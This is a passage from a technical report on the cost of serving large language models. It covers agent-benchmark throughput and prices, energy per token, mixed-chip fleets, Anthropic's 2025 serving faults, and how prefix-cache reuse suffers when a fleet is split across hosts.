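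Operators can also lower the cost per token by making users wait longer for the first one. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a change to the open-source engine SGLang that makes the machines run some decode steps between prefills, so that new requests can't hold up answers already in progress. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, output rose by 141%, but the median wait for the first token rose from 36.5 to 59 seconds. According to the paper, most services for AI agents start nine in ten answers within five seconds. A very low cost per token may therefore come from a system too slow for interactive use, although it could suit overnight jobs.

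### A benchmark built from coding agents

AgentX, which SemiAnalysis released in August 2026 as part of InferenceX, measures these costs on the work of AI agents. An agent uses tools and completes a task in many steps. Each step sends the whole history back to the model, so requests are very long and mostly repeat earlier ones. The median AgentX request has 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens, and a cache could in principle supply more than 96% of the input, according to vLLM.

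The benchmark, described in SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Benchmark Datasets*, replays 393 sessions in which the company's staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The company removed the prompts and code but kept the timing, the length of each request and the pattern of repeated text, then filled the gaps with synthetic text. Each test begins partway through the sessions, with the caches already filled, and measures an hour of work for a set number of simultaneous users. The full programme runs on more than 1,000 chips from several generations.

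vLLM's results use open models and keep nine in ten users above 50 tokens a second. The table combines its throughputs with three hourly prices per chip. The first is what a very large cloud company pays to own the chip, $2.31 for a GB300 and $2.26 for a B300. The second is the GB300's retail rent of $5.00, from SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*. The third is the B300's late-November rent of $10.85. The two chips cost almost the same to own, so the table applies both rents to both.

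| Model | Chips | Sessions at once | Tokens per chip per second | Cost per million tokens, owned | At $5.00 | At $10.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 1.6 trillion parameters | 12 GB300s | 256 | 83,000 | $0.008 | $0.017 | $0.036 |
| MiniMax M3, 428 billion | 2 B300s | 24 | 70,000 | $0.009 | $0.020 | $0.043 |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion | 16 GB300s | 48 | 11,800 | $0.054 | $0.118 | $0.255 |

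These costs are much lower than the example's $0.67 because they are averaged over all tokens, nearly all of which come from a cache. The cost of a whole request is easier to interpret. At a rent of $5.00, a median request to Kimi K3 costs about 1.7 cents, and a session with the median 43 turns costs roughly 70 cents.

vLLM compares its own figures with the list price of Claude Opus 5 and finds that the same traffic would cost $538 an hour there, against $37 for Kimi K3 on machines the operator owns. The comparison sets a price against a cost, for different models, and uses ownership costs that no tenant pays. It also assumes machines that are always busy. AgentX keeps its machines loaded for the whole hour, as does Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, a similar test, so neither benchmark measures utilisation. With Azure's pattern of coding traffic, every cost in the table would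 be 2.8 times higher.

AgentX does provide good evidence on how the size of an installation affects cost. The GB300 comes in racks of 72 linked chips and the B300 in servers of eight. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per dollar* shows that, at 76 tokens a second per user, a million Kimi K3 tokens cost $0.036 on the rack and $0.14 on the smaller servers. The model's weights would fill about 70% of an eight-chip server's memory, which leaves little room for batching. In that comparison, the smaller servers handled about seven sessions at once and the rack handled 171.

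A rack isn't always cheaper. Quilici and colleagues found that ordinary B200 and B300 servers beat the racks on MiniMax M3, which fits on two chips. This was partly because the program that assigns requests to chips had become a bottleneck and nobody had yet tuned the code for spreading the model across many chips. In SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs*, GB200 racks cost more than B300 servers even for Kimi K3, at $0.114 per million tokens against $0.103.

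Faster output raises the cost per token as much for agents as for shorter requests. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost on GB300 racks at $0.008 per million tokens when each user gets 103 tokens a second, and $0.11 when each gets 234. At the higher speed, the system serves about two sessions at once instead of 415.

Software improvements lower these costs faster than new hardware does. In November, SemiAnalysis listed the cost of serving the Chinese models GLM 5.2 and 5.3 on B200s at $0.029 per million tokens, 53% less than on the same chips in early October. The cost of serving Qwen3.5, another Chinese model, on B300s had fallen 72% since late September. Serving methods are valuable because a lab that finds such an improvement before its competitors and keeps it secret can serve the same traffic with about half the machines.

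Untuned software can also make an old chip look worse than it is. For Kimi K3, with each user receiving 212 tokens a second, SemiAnalysis puts the cost per million tokens at $4.85 on the H200 and $0.082 on the GB300. Quilici and colleagues attribute the H200 generation's poor results partly to engineers not tuning the code for it. On DeepSeek V4, they found the H200 competitive with newer chips on cost when there were few users.

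### Energy

The energy needed for a token is the machine's power divided by its output:

joules per token = watts ÷ tokens per second

If the example's 16 chips, with their servers and cooling, draw 24 kilowatts while processing 20,000 tokens per second, each token takes 1.2 joules. A million tokens take a third of a kilowatt-hour, which costs 2.7 cents at $0.08 per kilowatt-hour. Electricity for the whole installation costs $1.92 an hour, or 4% of the $48 rent.

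Even free electricity would therefore save at most 4%, and a fall in utilisation from 100% to 96% would cancel the saving. Most rents already include power, so the host might keep the saving. This limits the advantage of sites built around stranded power, which is cheap electricity that the grid can't deliver to other users. How soon a site opens matters more than its electricity price. A megawatt powers about 667 of the example's chips, which earn $2,000 an hour in rent and use $80 of electricity. A host that opens two weeks late loses about as much rent as the site's electricity costs in a year.

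Electricity is a slightly larger share of the cost for a company that owns its chips. SemiAnalysis lists the GB300's maximum power as 1.4 kilowatts, or 2.12 kilowatts including its share of the server, network and cooling. At $0.08 per kilowatt-hour, running at 2.12 kilowatts costs 17 cents an hour, which is 7% of the cost of owning the chip and 3% of its retail rent. At that power, vLLM's results work out to 0.18 joules per token for Kimi K3 and 0.026 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, again counting cached tokens. A median agent request uses about 7 watt-hours on Kimi K3 and 1 on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

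These are upper estimates, because 2.12 kilowatts is the power a data centre sets aside for the chip, and the chip may draw less. SemiAnalysis' *Energy per token* warns against mixing such figures with measurements taken during a run, which cover only the accelerators, not cooling. For the GB300, the difference between the chip alone and the full allowance is about 50%, so mixing the two can make a comparison badly wrong.

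Energy per token rises sharply as load falls, because machines draw power even when idle. Suppose the example's machines draw 10 kilowatts when idle and 24 at full load, rising steadily in between. They use 1.7 joules per token at half load and 5.7 at a tenth of full load, nearly five times the full-load figure. Real traffic can fall even lower. In the Azure records, coding traffic at its quietest was a thirty-fifth of its peak.

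Wang and colleagues found that two existing serving systems kept eight H100s near their top clock speed regardless of load. Choosing the best clock speed saved at least 16% of the energy in prefill and 27% in decode, and answers still arrived on time. Their system, Festina, also moves models onto fewer GPUs when traffic is light and switches off the rest. In tests on H100s, it used up to 56% less energy than other systems. The models in their first measurements had 7 to 24 billion parameters, small enough to share a GPU. A lab running many copies of a trillion-parameter model would have to switch off whole copies instead.

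Even so, the savings are small compared with the rent. Wang and colleagues estimate that Festina could save 2.8 million kilowatt-hours a month in a cloud of 10,000 H100s. At $0.08 per kilowatt-hour, that is $224,000, about 1% of the GPUs' $20 million monthly rent at October's price.

Some methods that raise output can use more energy. Li and colleagues compared running prefill and decode on separate A100s (older Nvidia GPUs) with letting both GPUs do both jobs. Separating the stages used more energy, even when each GPU ran at the clock speed best suited to its stage. They tested only two GPUs, without the fast links that large installations use, so the result may not hold for a rack of 72.

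Energy matters much more when a site can't get more power, since output per megawatt then limits how many tokens it can sell. Nvidia's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* cites InferenceX results showing that the GB300 produces up to 10 times as much per watt as the H100 generation on Kimi K2.6, and up to 25 times as much on DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports that Nvidia's next rack, Vera Rubin, produced 5.4 times as much per megawatt as the GB200 on DeepSeek R1 in tests using early samples. Nvidia reports that Vera Rubin produces up to 30 times as much per megawatt as the GB300 on AgentX, but this is a preview result and the highest figure in the comparison, so the gain in ordinary use is probably smaller.

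At 1.2 joules per token, a megawatt of the example's H200s produces about 830,000 tokens a second. If GB300s achieved the full tenfold improvement, the same megawatt would produce about 8.3 million. The lab would save only about 2.4 cents on electricity per million tokens, but it could serve ten times as many users with the building's existing power connection.

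## Running one model on several kinds of chip

A lab that rents from several hosts usually ends up with several kinds of chip, as Anthropic has. Each kind needs its own version of much of the serving stack, and the lab has to make sure users get equally good answers from every kind. In return, the lab has a wider choice of hosts and can sometimes save money by giving each chip the work it does most cheaply.

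### What a lab must redo for each chip

Much of the work goes into the chip code, the small programs that carry out the model's main operations. These include multiplying matrices, reading the KV cache, sending tokens to experts and choosing the next token. Engineers tune each program to a chip's memory and arithmetic units, so code that is fast on one chip may run slowly on another or not at all.

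Number formats differ too. A chip reaches its top speed only in certain short formats, and *HBM Is Not All You Need* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that these formats rarely match across vendors or even across generations. Nvidia's preferred format went from 16 bits on the A100 to 8 on the H100 and 4 on the B200, and AMD has its own 4-bit format. Tenstorrent, a smaller chip company, uses an 8-bit format in which a block of numbers shares one exponent. Converting weights to another format changes their values slightly, so the lab must check that the model's answers haven't got worse.

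Chips also arrange the same data differently in memory. Tenstorrent's chips keep the KV cache in tiles of 32 by 32 numbers, while Nvidia's code reads it row by row and expects the numbers within each key in a different order. If one chip does prefill and the other does decode, software has to convert every cache. *Disaggregated Prefill and Decoding Inference System for Large Language Model Serving* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for GPUs from different vendors that has a separate module for this conversion.

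A large model also needs fast communication between chips, and each vendor has its own links and libraries. Wei and colleagues found that the standard way of copying data out of a Tenstorrent chip ran at 0.93 gigabytes per second, so copying out a one-gigabyte cache would take more than a second. They wrote a replacement seven times faster.

The lab then has to test the model on each kind of chip. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes "strict equivalence standards" meant to give users the same quality whichever chip serves them. Anthropic therefore has to check every infrastructure change on all platforms and configurations.

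Most of these costs are fixed. Writing the code, choosing the formats and building the tests take about as much work for 16 chips as for 16,000, so the cost per chip is highest in small deployments. Some of the work must be repeated for each new model design or chip generation. The costs of translating caches and keeping spare machines of each kind for busy periods grow with the fleet.

Money may not be the tightest limit. According to a summary of a June 2026 interview by DigitalToday, a Korean news site, OpenAI's head of computing, Sachin Katti, said the biggest bottlenecks in adding capacity were power and the engineering capability to bring new hardware online, "rather than chips".

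### Why different work suits different chips

*Coral* (Mei, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compares five Nvidia GPUs by their average rent on three clouds. The table gives each rent as a multiple of the L4's, which is the lowest, and shows what a lab gets for each unit of rent.

| GPU | Rent | Memory per unit of rent | Bandwidth per unit of rent | Trillion operations a second per unit of rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
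| H100 | 7.6 | 10.5 GB | 0.44 TB/s | 130 |
| A100 | 3.5 | 22.8 GB | 0.58 TB/s | 89 |
| L40S | 2.2 | 21.5 GB | 0.39 TB/s | 162 |
| L4 | 1.0 | 24.0 GB | 0.30 TB/s | 121 |
| A10G | 1.2 | 19.7 GB | 0.49 TB/s | 57 |

For the money, the L40S offers the most arithmetic, which suits prefill, and the A100 offers the most bandwidth, which suits decode. The H100 doesn't come first in any column. But these ratios don't account for each chip's memory capacity or speed. An L4 has only 24 gigabytes of memory, so the example model's weights alone would fill 42 of them, and the traffic between so many small chips would slow every step. Large models and tight limits on delay both favour big, fast chips, even at a higher price per operation.

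A cheap GPU with a small memory may be enough for short requests but not for long ones, which need larger caches. Research on mixing GPUs for this reason goes back to *Mélange* (Griggs, Liu and colleagues, 2024). According to Mei and colleagues' summary, it showed that the best GPU depends on the workload and on how quickly answers must arrive. *Mélange* kept each copy of a model on a single type of GPU.

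*Cronus* (2025) describes a problem with splitting prefill and decode between strong and weak GPUs. Expensive GPUs usually have more compute, memory and bandwidth, so if the strong GPU does prefill, it finishes early and waits for the weak one, which also has little room for caches. A lab with thousands of chips can correct this by renting more weak GPUs, but an operator with one of each can't.

Work can be divided more clearly between chips with different types of memory. Top GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is fast but expensive. According to Wei and colleagues, it made up 18% of the A100's manufacturing cost and 45% of the B200's. They measured that about 97% of an A100's memory bandwidth was unused during prefill of 4,000 tokens, so they ran prefill on four Tenstorrent chips with ordinary graphics memory, at roughly $1,300 each, and decode on one A100.

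This system served up to 3.2 times as many requests on time as the best alternative Wei and colleagues tested, and up to 4.8 times as many per dollar. With the smallest model, which has 4 billion parameters, two A100s did better on short inputs, serving 45.6 requests a second against the system's 24. The researchers turned off cache reuse in every system because the Tenstorrent software lacked it, and this favored the cheaper chips. In a coding agent's traffic, a cache can supply nearly all the input, which leaves far less prefill to move to cheaper chips.

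*HAWK* (2026) does the reverse, running prefill on GPUs and decode on NPUs, chips designed specifically for neural networks, because the NPUs matched the GPUs' decode performance at higher efficiency. Whether a lab should use its GPUs for prefill or decode depends on which other chips it can pair them with.

### Choosing machines and routing requests

A lab with a mixed fleet has to decide how many chips of each kind to rent and which work to send to each. In a simple form, the problem is to

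minimise Σ (p_c × n_c)

subject to n_c ≥ Σ (x_rc × d_r ÷ t_rc) for every chip type c, with the shares x_rc adding up to 1 for every type of work r.

Here p_c is the hourly rent for one chip of type c, and n_c is the number rented. The demand for work of type r, in tokens per second, is d_r, and x_rc is the share of it that goes to chip type c. t_rc is the number of tokens per second of that work that one such chip can process while meeting the delay limit. If the chip is too slow to meet the limit, its share of that work has to be zero.

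Suppose the example model receives 1,000 requests a second, each with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, and none of the input is cached. The lab can rent an H200 for $3 an hour. It processes 7,000 tokens a second in prefill or 3,000 in decode, the same rates as the Mooncake team's H200s. The lab can also rent an imaginary chip with cheaper memory for $1.50 an hour. That chip processes 5,000 tokens a second in prefill but only 500 in decode.

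| Fleet | H200s | Cheaper chips | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200s only | 1,477 | 0 | $4,431 |
| Cheaper chips only | 0 | 3,600 | $5,400 |
| Cheaper chips for prefill, H200s for decode | 334 | 1,600 | $3,402 |
| The same, but with urgent prefill on H200s | 620 | 1,200 | $3,660 |

The cheaper chip is a bad choice by itself, but using it only for prefill cuts the bill by 23%. In the last row, a quarter of the input belongs to users who need their first token sooner than the cheaper chip can deliver it. Sending that input to H200s reduces the saving to 17%, or $771 an hour.

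The saving is more likely to justify the work at a larger lab. If adapting the serving stack costs $5 million, about what ten engineers might cost in a year, this lab would recover the money in nine months. A lab with a tenth of the traffic would need more than seven years, by which time both chips would be obsolete.

A specialised fleet is also less able to handle changes in traffic. Suppose users start sending half as much input and asking for twice as much output. The fleet of H200s can handle this by moving chips from prefill to decode, with some to spare. The mixed fleet in the last row produces 13% less output than users want, because its idle prefill chips are so slow at decode.

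The example also leaves out the transfer of each request's KV cache between chips. The cache is about half a gigabyte, and sending it takes about 50 milliseconds over the 100-gigabit network that Wei and colleagues used. Under load, they hid most of this delay by sending each layer's cache while the chip was still working on later layers.

Real scheduling is harder because one copy of a model can also run across several kinds of GPU, and the number of possible layouts grows very quickly. Mei and colleagues report that Helix, an earlier system, needed four hours to place one model on 24 machines. Prices and demand would have changed by then. Their system, Coral, works out in advance the best layout for each of thousands of small groups of machines. It then only has to choose which groups to rent while the service is running, which takes from under a second to about two minutes.

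### How much mixed fleets have saved

In *BOUTE*, Jiang, Fu and Yoneki (2026) tested a system that chooses both the GPU and the model for each question. It used two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and four types of Nvidia GPU, from the H100 at about $3 an hour to the RTX 4090, a gaming card, at $0.59. A small router estimated how hard each question was and sent the easy ones to the smaller model.

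For about $21 an hour, a lab could rent either 8 H100s or 24 RTX 5090s, which are newer gaming cards. Slow answers from the small model arrived 1.5 times as fast on the gaming cards as on the H100s, but those from the large model arrived twice as fast on the H100s.

Jiang and colleagues report an average saving of 38%, but most of it does not come from mixing hardware. In one test, the system had to score 87 on school mathematics problems and return 95% of answers within eight seconds. The large model alone cost $61.83 an hour on H100s and $56.24 on mixed GPUs. With good routing between the large model and a smaller one, the cost fell to $38.41 on H100s alone and $32.25 with cheaper GPUs added.

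Mixed GPUs saved an average of 15% across four such tests when the system used both models. They saved 8% to 9% for the large model alone. The smaller figure is the better guide for a lab running a single model on several kinds of chip.

Coral's reported savings are larger. On real hardware, Mei and colleagues served three open models of 14 to 32 billion parameters on 20 to 40 GPUs of three types. Coral cost 38% less than a baseline that could mix GPU types across copies of a model but not within a copy. In simulations with 100 to 300 GPUs and models of up to 235 billion parameters, it cost 68% less. The simulated delays were within about 7% of real ones on average, so the simulation is probably sound, but the size of the saving depends heavily on the baseline.

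Much of that saving may come from sources other than the mix of chips. The baseline ran its largest model on whole servers of eight identical GPUs, while Coral combined cheaper machines with one or two GPUs each. For prefill on that model, the best mixture of H100s and L40Ss processed 526 tokens a second per dollar, only 9% more than the 481 for the best arrangement of H100s alone. When most requests went to a small model that fitted on one or two GPUs, Coral was about 10% cheaper than the baselines.

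The evidence comes mostly from small open models on rented Nvidia GPUs, so it is of little use for judging savings at the largest labs. Those GPUs share most of their software, and the experiments therefore leave out most of the cost of moving to another vendor's chip. Coral's method of mixing GPUs within one copy of a model also keeps the experts of each layer inside a single machine, because in a wider arrangement every chip would wait for the slowest. This limit matters for the example model, since efficient installations of trillion-parameter models spread those experts over dozens of chips. A lab would probably use one kind of chip for each copy, or at least for each stage. The remaining savings would be of the kind in the two-chip example, and there are no public measurements of these for frontier models across TPUs, Trainium and GPUs.

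### When the same model gives worse answers

In August and early September 2025, three overlapping faults made some of Claude's answers worse. The first began on 5 August, when Anthropic's router started sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for inputs of a million tokens, a feature the company had not yet released. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing sent many more to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

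About 30% of people using Claude Code had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Some had many, because the router tended to send a user's later requests to the same server as the first. The share of requests misrouted peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's cloud.

The other two faults were specific to TPUs. On 25 August, engineers installed a faulty configuration on the TPU servers, and a speed optimisation began to give high probabilities to tokens that should almost never appear. Some users who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and some code contained obvious errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for three days and Sonnet 4 for about a week.

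The last fault began with a mismatch in number formats. To choose a token, the software ranks the candidates by probability, and it does this across many chips because the model is spread over them. Anthropic's code calculated the probabilities in 16 bits, but Google's compiler, which translates the code into instructions for the TPU, moved some steps to 32 bits to make them faster. The steps could then produce different results for which token was the most probable, and the software sometimes dropped that token. Anthropic had patched this in December 2024.

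On 26 August 2025, Anthropic's engineers corrected the mismatch and removed the patch. The patch had also been hiding a bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results at certain batch sizes. The bug could disappear when engineers turned on debugging tools, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5 and suspected it on two other models. It switched to an exact method, which was slightly less efficient. It also worked with Google's engineers on the compiler, which meant showing them an example of the failing code.

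Anthropic began to investigate only in late August, weeks after the first complaints. Its tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, which made the faults harder to reproduce. Each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints looked like random variation. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but nobody at first connected the rise with that day's load-balancing change. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the live service.

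Using several platforms made these faults harder to find but also limited the damage, since neither TPU fault reached users on Amazon's or Google's cloud services. However, repairs took longer to reach some hosts. When Anthropic published its account, the routing fix was in place on its own service and Google's cloud but was still being rolled out to Amazon's Bedrock.

A lab that publishes its weights has less control over how the model runs, because hosts choose their own software and number formats. Moonshot AI therefore offers a set of tests, Kimi Vendor Verifier, to distinguish faults in a host's software from weaknesses in the model. AMD (2026) used it to test a 4-bit version of Kimi K2.6 running on its own MI355X chips. Agents use tools by writing structured requests, and 54 of the model's 1,024 requests on AMD's system were malformed, compared with none of 1,012 on Moonshot's own service.

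At that rate, an agent that makes 43 such requests in a session would have about a 90% chance of at least one malformed request, if the errors are independent. AMD then forced the output to follow the required structure, and the errors disappeared. The first version had passed Moonshot's deployment test, which measures how well the system agrees with a reference about when to use a tool. So a host can meet the lab's published standard and still serve a noticeably less reliable model. This is one chip company's test of its own system, so it doesn't show how much hosts differ in general.

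### Making serving software portable

Open-source engines hide some of the differences between chips. Wei and colleagues ran vLLM on both Tenstorrent and Nvidia hardware, and AMD and Moonshot used SGLang. But much of the work of supporting each chip is in the software beneath the engine. Wei and colleagues had to modify Tenstorrent's software to find out when each layer's cache was ready to send. AMD supplied its own software for communication and caching, and rewrote the program that splits text into tokens to suit its processors.

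OpenAI is trying to automate more of this work. It relied entirely on Nvidia's chips for years but has now signed contracts for chips from Amazon, AMD and Cerebras. According to DigitalToday, it is developing a software layer that would let its staff run a job without worrying about which kind of server it uses. Katti expects AI to write optimised code for each chip, which would make developers less dependent on CUDA, Nvidia's programming tools. The Information reported in June 2026 that OpenAI was open to releasing the software publicly.

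The company now also has its own chip to support. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, Friar (2026) reports that this chip, Jalapeño, delivered more peak output per kilowatt than the commercial systems in a public comparison. The main test used GPT-OSS 120B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, and the chip also performed well on DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2. Friar also cites bargaining power over prices as one reason to use many suppliers.

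If AI can write good chip code cheaply, adding a new kind of chip could become worthwhile for much smaller labs. In the two-chip example, if the work cost $500,000 instead of $5 million, the lab with a tenth of the traffic would recover that cost in nine months. Testing would then make up a larger share of the cost, because a lab would have more versions of its software to compare and its engineers would have written less of the code themselves.

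## How a divided fleet loses cache reuse

A lab that spreads one model over several hosts also splits up its KV caches, which let it skip prefill on text the model has already processed. Each cache is stored on particular machines, and if a user's next request goes to other machines, they have to process the whole text again. This adds little work for short questions, but coding agents resend almost everything at every step, so cache misses can multiply prefill work several times over.

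### How prefix caching works

From the model's second layer on, the keys and values stored for a token depend on that token and all earlier ones, but never on later ones. The keys and values for the first 20,000 tokens of a conversation therefore stay valid when the user adds text at the end, but changing the first word makes nearly all of them wrong. As a result, the engine can reuse stored keys and values only for an unbroken stretch of text from the beginning, called the prefix.

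Comparing whole texts would be slow, so engines usually divide the input into blocks and compute a hash for each one. A hash is a short code that almost never comes out the same for different data. Each block's hash also covers the one before it:

hash of block n = H(hash of block n − 1, tokens in block n)

H is the hash function. If two requests have the same hash for block 100, all of their first 100 blocks match. The engine looks up a new request's hashes and reuses the stored results up to the last match. With blocks of 64 tokens, an input of 118,000 tokens has 1,844 hashes, and changing its first token changes all of them.

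Developers often break cache matches by accident. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Prompt caching*, a request to Claude begins with the definitions of the agent's tools, followed by the standing instructions and then the messages. Changing one tool definition invalidates the cache for the whole request, and a timestamp in the instructions prevents reuse of all the messages after it. Some programming languages write the fields of a tool call in random order, which also prevents a match.

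Agents also cause cache misses when they summarise a history that has grown too long. *Full-Stack Optimizations for Agentic Inference with Dynamo* (Dhanani and Kosec, 2026), which describes Nvidia's software for managing large fleets, gives the example of an agent that condenses about 175,000 tokens to 40,000. These misses happen on a single machine too, so a lab can't attribute all its cache misses to having several hosts.

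The fastest place to keep a cache is the accelerator's own memory, but space there is limited. With the example model, a conversation of 118,000 tokens uses 7.4 gigabytes, so the 1,030 gigabytes left over on 16 H200s would hold about 140 such conversations. Engines can also copy caches to the server's ordinary memory, its disks, or storage elsewhere on the network. Quilici and colleagues report a test in which reloading 32,000 tokens from ordinary memory took 0.32 seconds, while recomputing them took about 2.5 seconds. On DeepSeek V4, copying caches to ordinary memory raised output by 81.7% compared with recomputing whatever no longer fitted on the accelerators.

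When memory fills up, most engines delete the cache entries that have gone unused longest. Dhanani and Kosec point out that this treats all text alike, although an agent reuses its instructions at every step and almost never reuses its finished reasoning. On a busy machine, the engine can delete an agent's whole cached history while the agent waits 2 to 30 seconds for a tool. Commercial services set minimum lifetimes instead. Anthropic's default is five minutes, counted from the start of the last request that used the entry. OpenAI's default is 30 minutes for recent models.

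Keeping a cache on the accelerators also costs money. One 118,000-token conversation takes up 0.7% of the cache space on the example's 16 chips, or about 34 cents an hour of the $48 hourly rent. Recomputing it would cost about 1.4 cents. When other requests need the space, keeping the conversation there saves money only if its next request arrives within about two and a half minutes. Most requests in AgentX, the benchmark built from coding sessions, arrive sooner than that. The median pause between turns is 3.84 seconds, and only about a tenth of pauses last more than a minute. When pauses are longer, it makes sense to move the cache to cheaper memory.

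### Fifty turns of a coding agent

An agent might begin with 20,000 tokens of instructions, tool definitions and code, then add 2,000 tokens on each later turn and send the whole history back every time. Its fiftieth request would contain 118,000 tokens, and all fifty requests together would contain 3.45 million. With full reuse, the machines would process each of the 118,000 tokens once. With no reuse, they would process all 3.45 million, about 29 times as many.

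Suppose the cache is missing on a share m of the later turns, and the machines recompute those turns in full. The expected total is

tokens processed = 118,000 + m × 3,332,000

where 3,332,000 is the amount of repeated text in turns 2 to 50. If one later turn in ten misses, the total is about 451,000, nearly four times the best case.

The next table adds the cost of the machines. It assumes the Mooncake team's speeds, a price of $3 an hour per chip, and 444 output tokens per turn, the median in AgentX. Those speeds come from tests with short inputs. Long histories slow both stages, so a real session would cost more.

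| Later turns that miss | Input tokens processed | Cache hit rate | Machine cost of the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 118,000 | 96.6% | 2.0 cents |
| 1 in 100 | 151,000 | 95.6% | 2.4 cents |
| 1 in 10 | 451,000 | 86.9% | 6.0 cents |
| All | 3,450,000 | 0% | 41.7 cents |

A session costs three times as much when the cache hit rate falls from 97% to 87%. Prefill work depends on the share of tokens that miss the cache, and that share rises from 3.4% to 13.1%.

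A cache miss also delays other users. While a machine recomputes 100,000 tokens, short requests queue behind the long request. vLLM can limit how many tokens a single request processes in each step. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, a limit of 512 tokens raised total output by up to 93%, although the long request then waited longer for its first token.

### Measured hit rates

Hit rates depend heavily on the kind of traffic. DeepSeek's rate of 56.3% dates from February 2025, before coding agents became common. Kiyawat and Skadron cite rates of 50% to 90% in production systems. In two customer examples from OpenAI, a program that grades finished conversations against fixed instructions reached about 70%, and an agent that uses tools reached more than 90%.

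For sessions with Claude Code, Dhanani and Kosec report cache hit rates of 85% to 97% on each call after the first. Over one session of 42 calls, the service read 891,000 tokens from its cache and wrote 76,000 to it. The figures for teams of agents are less clear. One team of four had a combined rate of 97.2%, but elsewhere they give an average of 79.4% for team members. They attribute the lower figure to each member's first call, when the cache holds nothing for that agent, but don't reconcile the two figures.

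Good AgentX runs come fairly close to the 96% hit rate that the traffic allows. In tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, Quilici and colleagues ran 384 sessions at once on B300s and found 91% of the input in accelerator memory and 1% in ordinary memory. On B200s with 196 sessions, the figures were 73% and nearly 20%. The totals are almost equal, but the B200s fetched much more of their input from ordinary memory, which is slower. For this reason, SemiAnalysis' *Prefix cache hit rate* advises reading a hit rate together with the type of memory that supplied the tokens.

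AgentX differs from real traffic in two ways that affect these rates. It puts a unique marker at the start of each replayed session, so sessions can't share cached instructions, which lowers the rate. It also caps every pause at five minutes, so fewer caches go out of use and the rate rises.

### What several hosts do to the hit rate

Suppose a router sends each turn of the fifty-turn session to one of several separate caches at random. A cache that has handled an earlier turn still holds the history up to that turn, so the machines process only what the agent has added since. The expected totals below assume that no cache deletes anything.

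| Separate caches | Input tokens processed | Multiple of the best case | Cache hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 118,000 | 1.0 | 96.6% |
| 2 | 232,000 | 2.0 | 93.3% |
| 4 | 448,000 | 3.8 | 87.0% |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 8.5 | 71.0% |
| 100 | 2,890,000 | 24.5 | 16.2% |

Real results can be much worse, because duplicate copies of each history take up space and engines delete caches. Quilici and colleagues describe a test of MiniMax M3 in which each of four linked GB200s had a private quarter of the cache. With 32 sessions, the hit rate was 28.8%, although the traffic would have allowed 96.0%. With 40 sessions, output was 40% lower than when the four chips worked as one, and the slowest tenth of first tokens took more than three times as long. Each quarter was probably too small to keep the sessions it received. Those chips were in the same rack, and a lab whose caches are on different companies'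 hardware has fewer ways to correct the problem.

Dividing the fleet also requires every cache to hold its own copy of common text. An agent's instructions and tool definitions total about 32,000 tokens in Dhanani and Kosec's example, and if an agent starts four helpers on four machines, each machine processes that text separately. This adds little work for very popular instructions, because every machine uses them constantly and keeps them cached.

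Dividing a fleet reduces cache reuse more for text that is requested less often. Suppose requests with one company's instructions arrive at random, once a minute on average, and a cache keeps an entry for five minutes after its last use. A single cache would have the instructions ready for 99% of the requests. If a lab spreads the requests evenly over ten caches, each receives one every ten minutes on average and has the instructions ready for only 39% of them.

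Smaller pools of memory may also lower the hit rate. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* reports that accelerator memory held 43 million tokens of text in the B300 test and 22 million in the B200 test. The B200s also had about half as many sessions, so the space per session was nearly the same, but a much smaller share of their input was already in that memory. One possible reason is that a few very long sessions can fill a small pool, while long and short sessions average out in a larger one. Because the tests used different chips, they don't establish that pool size caused the difference.

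Using hosts with different chips or software reduces cache reuse further. Caches have to be converted between chips, and each engine has to handle new model designs correctly. Some recent models have layers that attend only to the latest tokens. To resume a conversation, the engine needs a saved snapshot of those layers. AMD's own engine, ATOM, used to find matching text in the cache but discard the match because the snapshot was missing. Fixing this raised the hit rate on one AgentX test from 5.6% to 96.45%. A lab that uses a different engine at each host has to find and fix such faults in every engine.

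Some barriers between caches are deliberate. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lets different customer organisations share a cache, partly because faster answers could reveal what another customer had sent. OpenAI also doesn't reuse caches across its regional boundaries for data processing. When a marketplace routes an open model's requests among many companies, each company has its own cache and prices, so a customer may pay very different amounts for the same prompt unless they stay with one host.

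The largest losses come when a host fails. If it ran 250 of the lab's 1,000 copies of the example model, up to 4.1 billion tokens of cached text would disappear. The other 12,000 chips could recompute it all in about 49 seconds if they did nothing else, or in a little over three minutes if a quarter of them handled prefill. Not every user would return at once, but if the remaining machines' caches are already full, each session that moves in pushes out another and causes more misses. Moving users to a smaller model during the failure doesn't avoid the recomputation, because one model can't use another's keys and values. OpenAI lists an unplanned change of model among the causes of cache misses.

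### Sending requests back to their caches

The simplest remedy is to keep each session in one place. A router can hash the session's identifier to pick the same machine for each request. With several hosts, the lab can choose one when the session begins and keep the session there unless that host fails.

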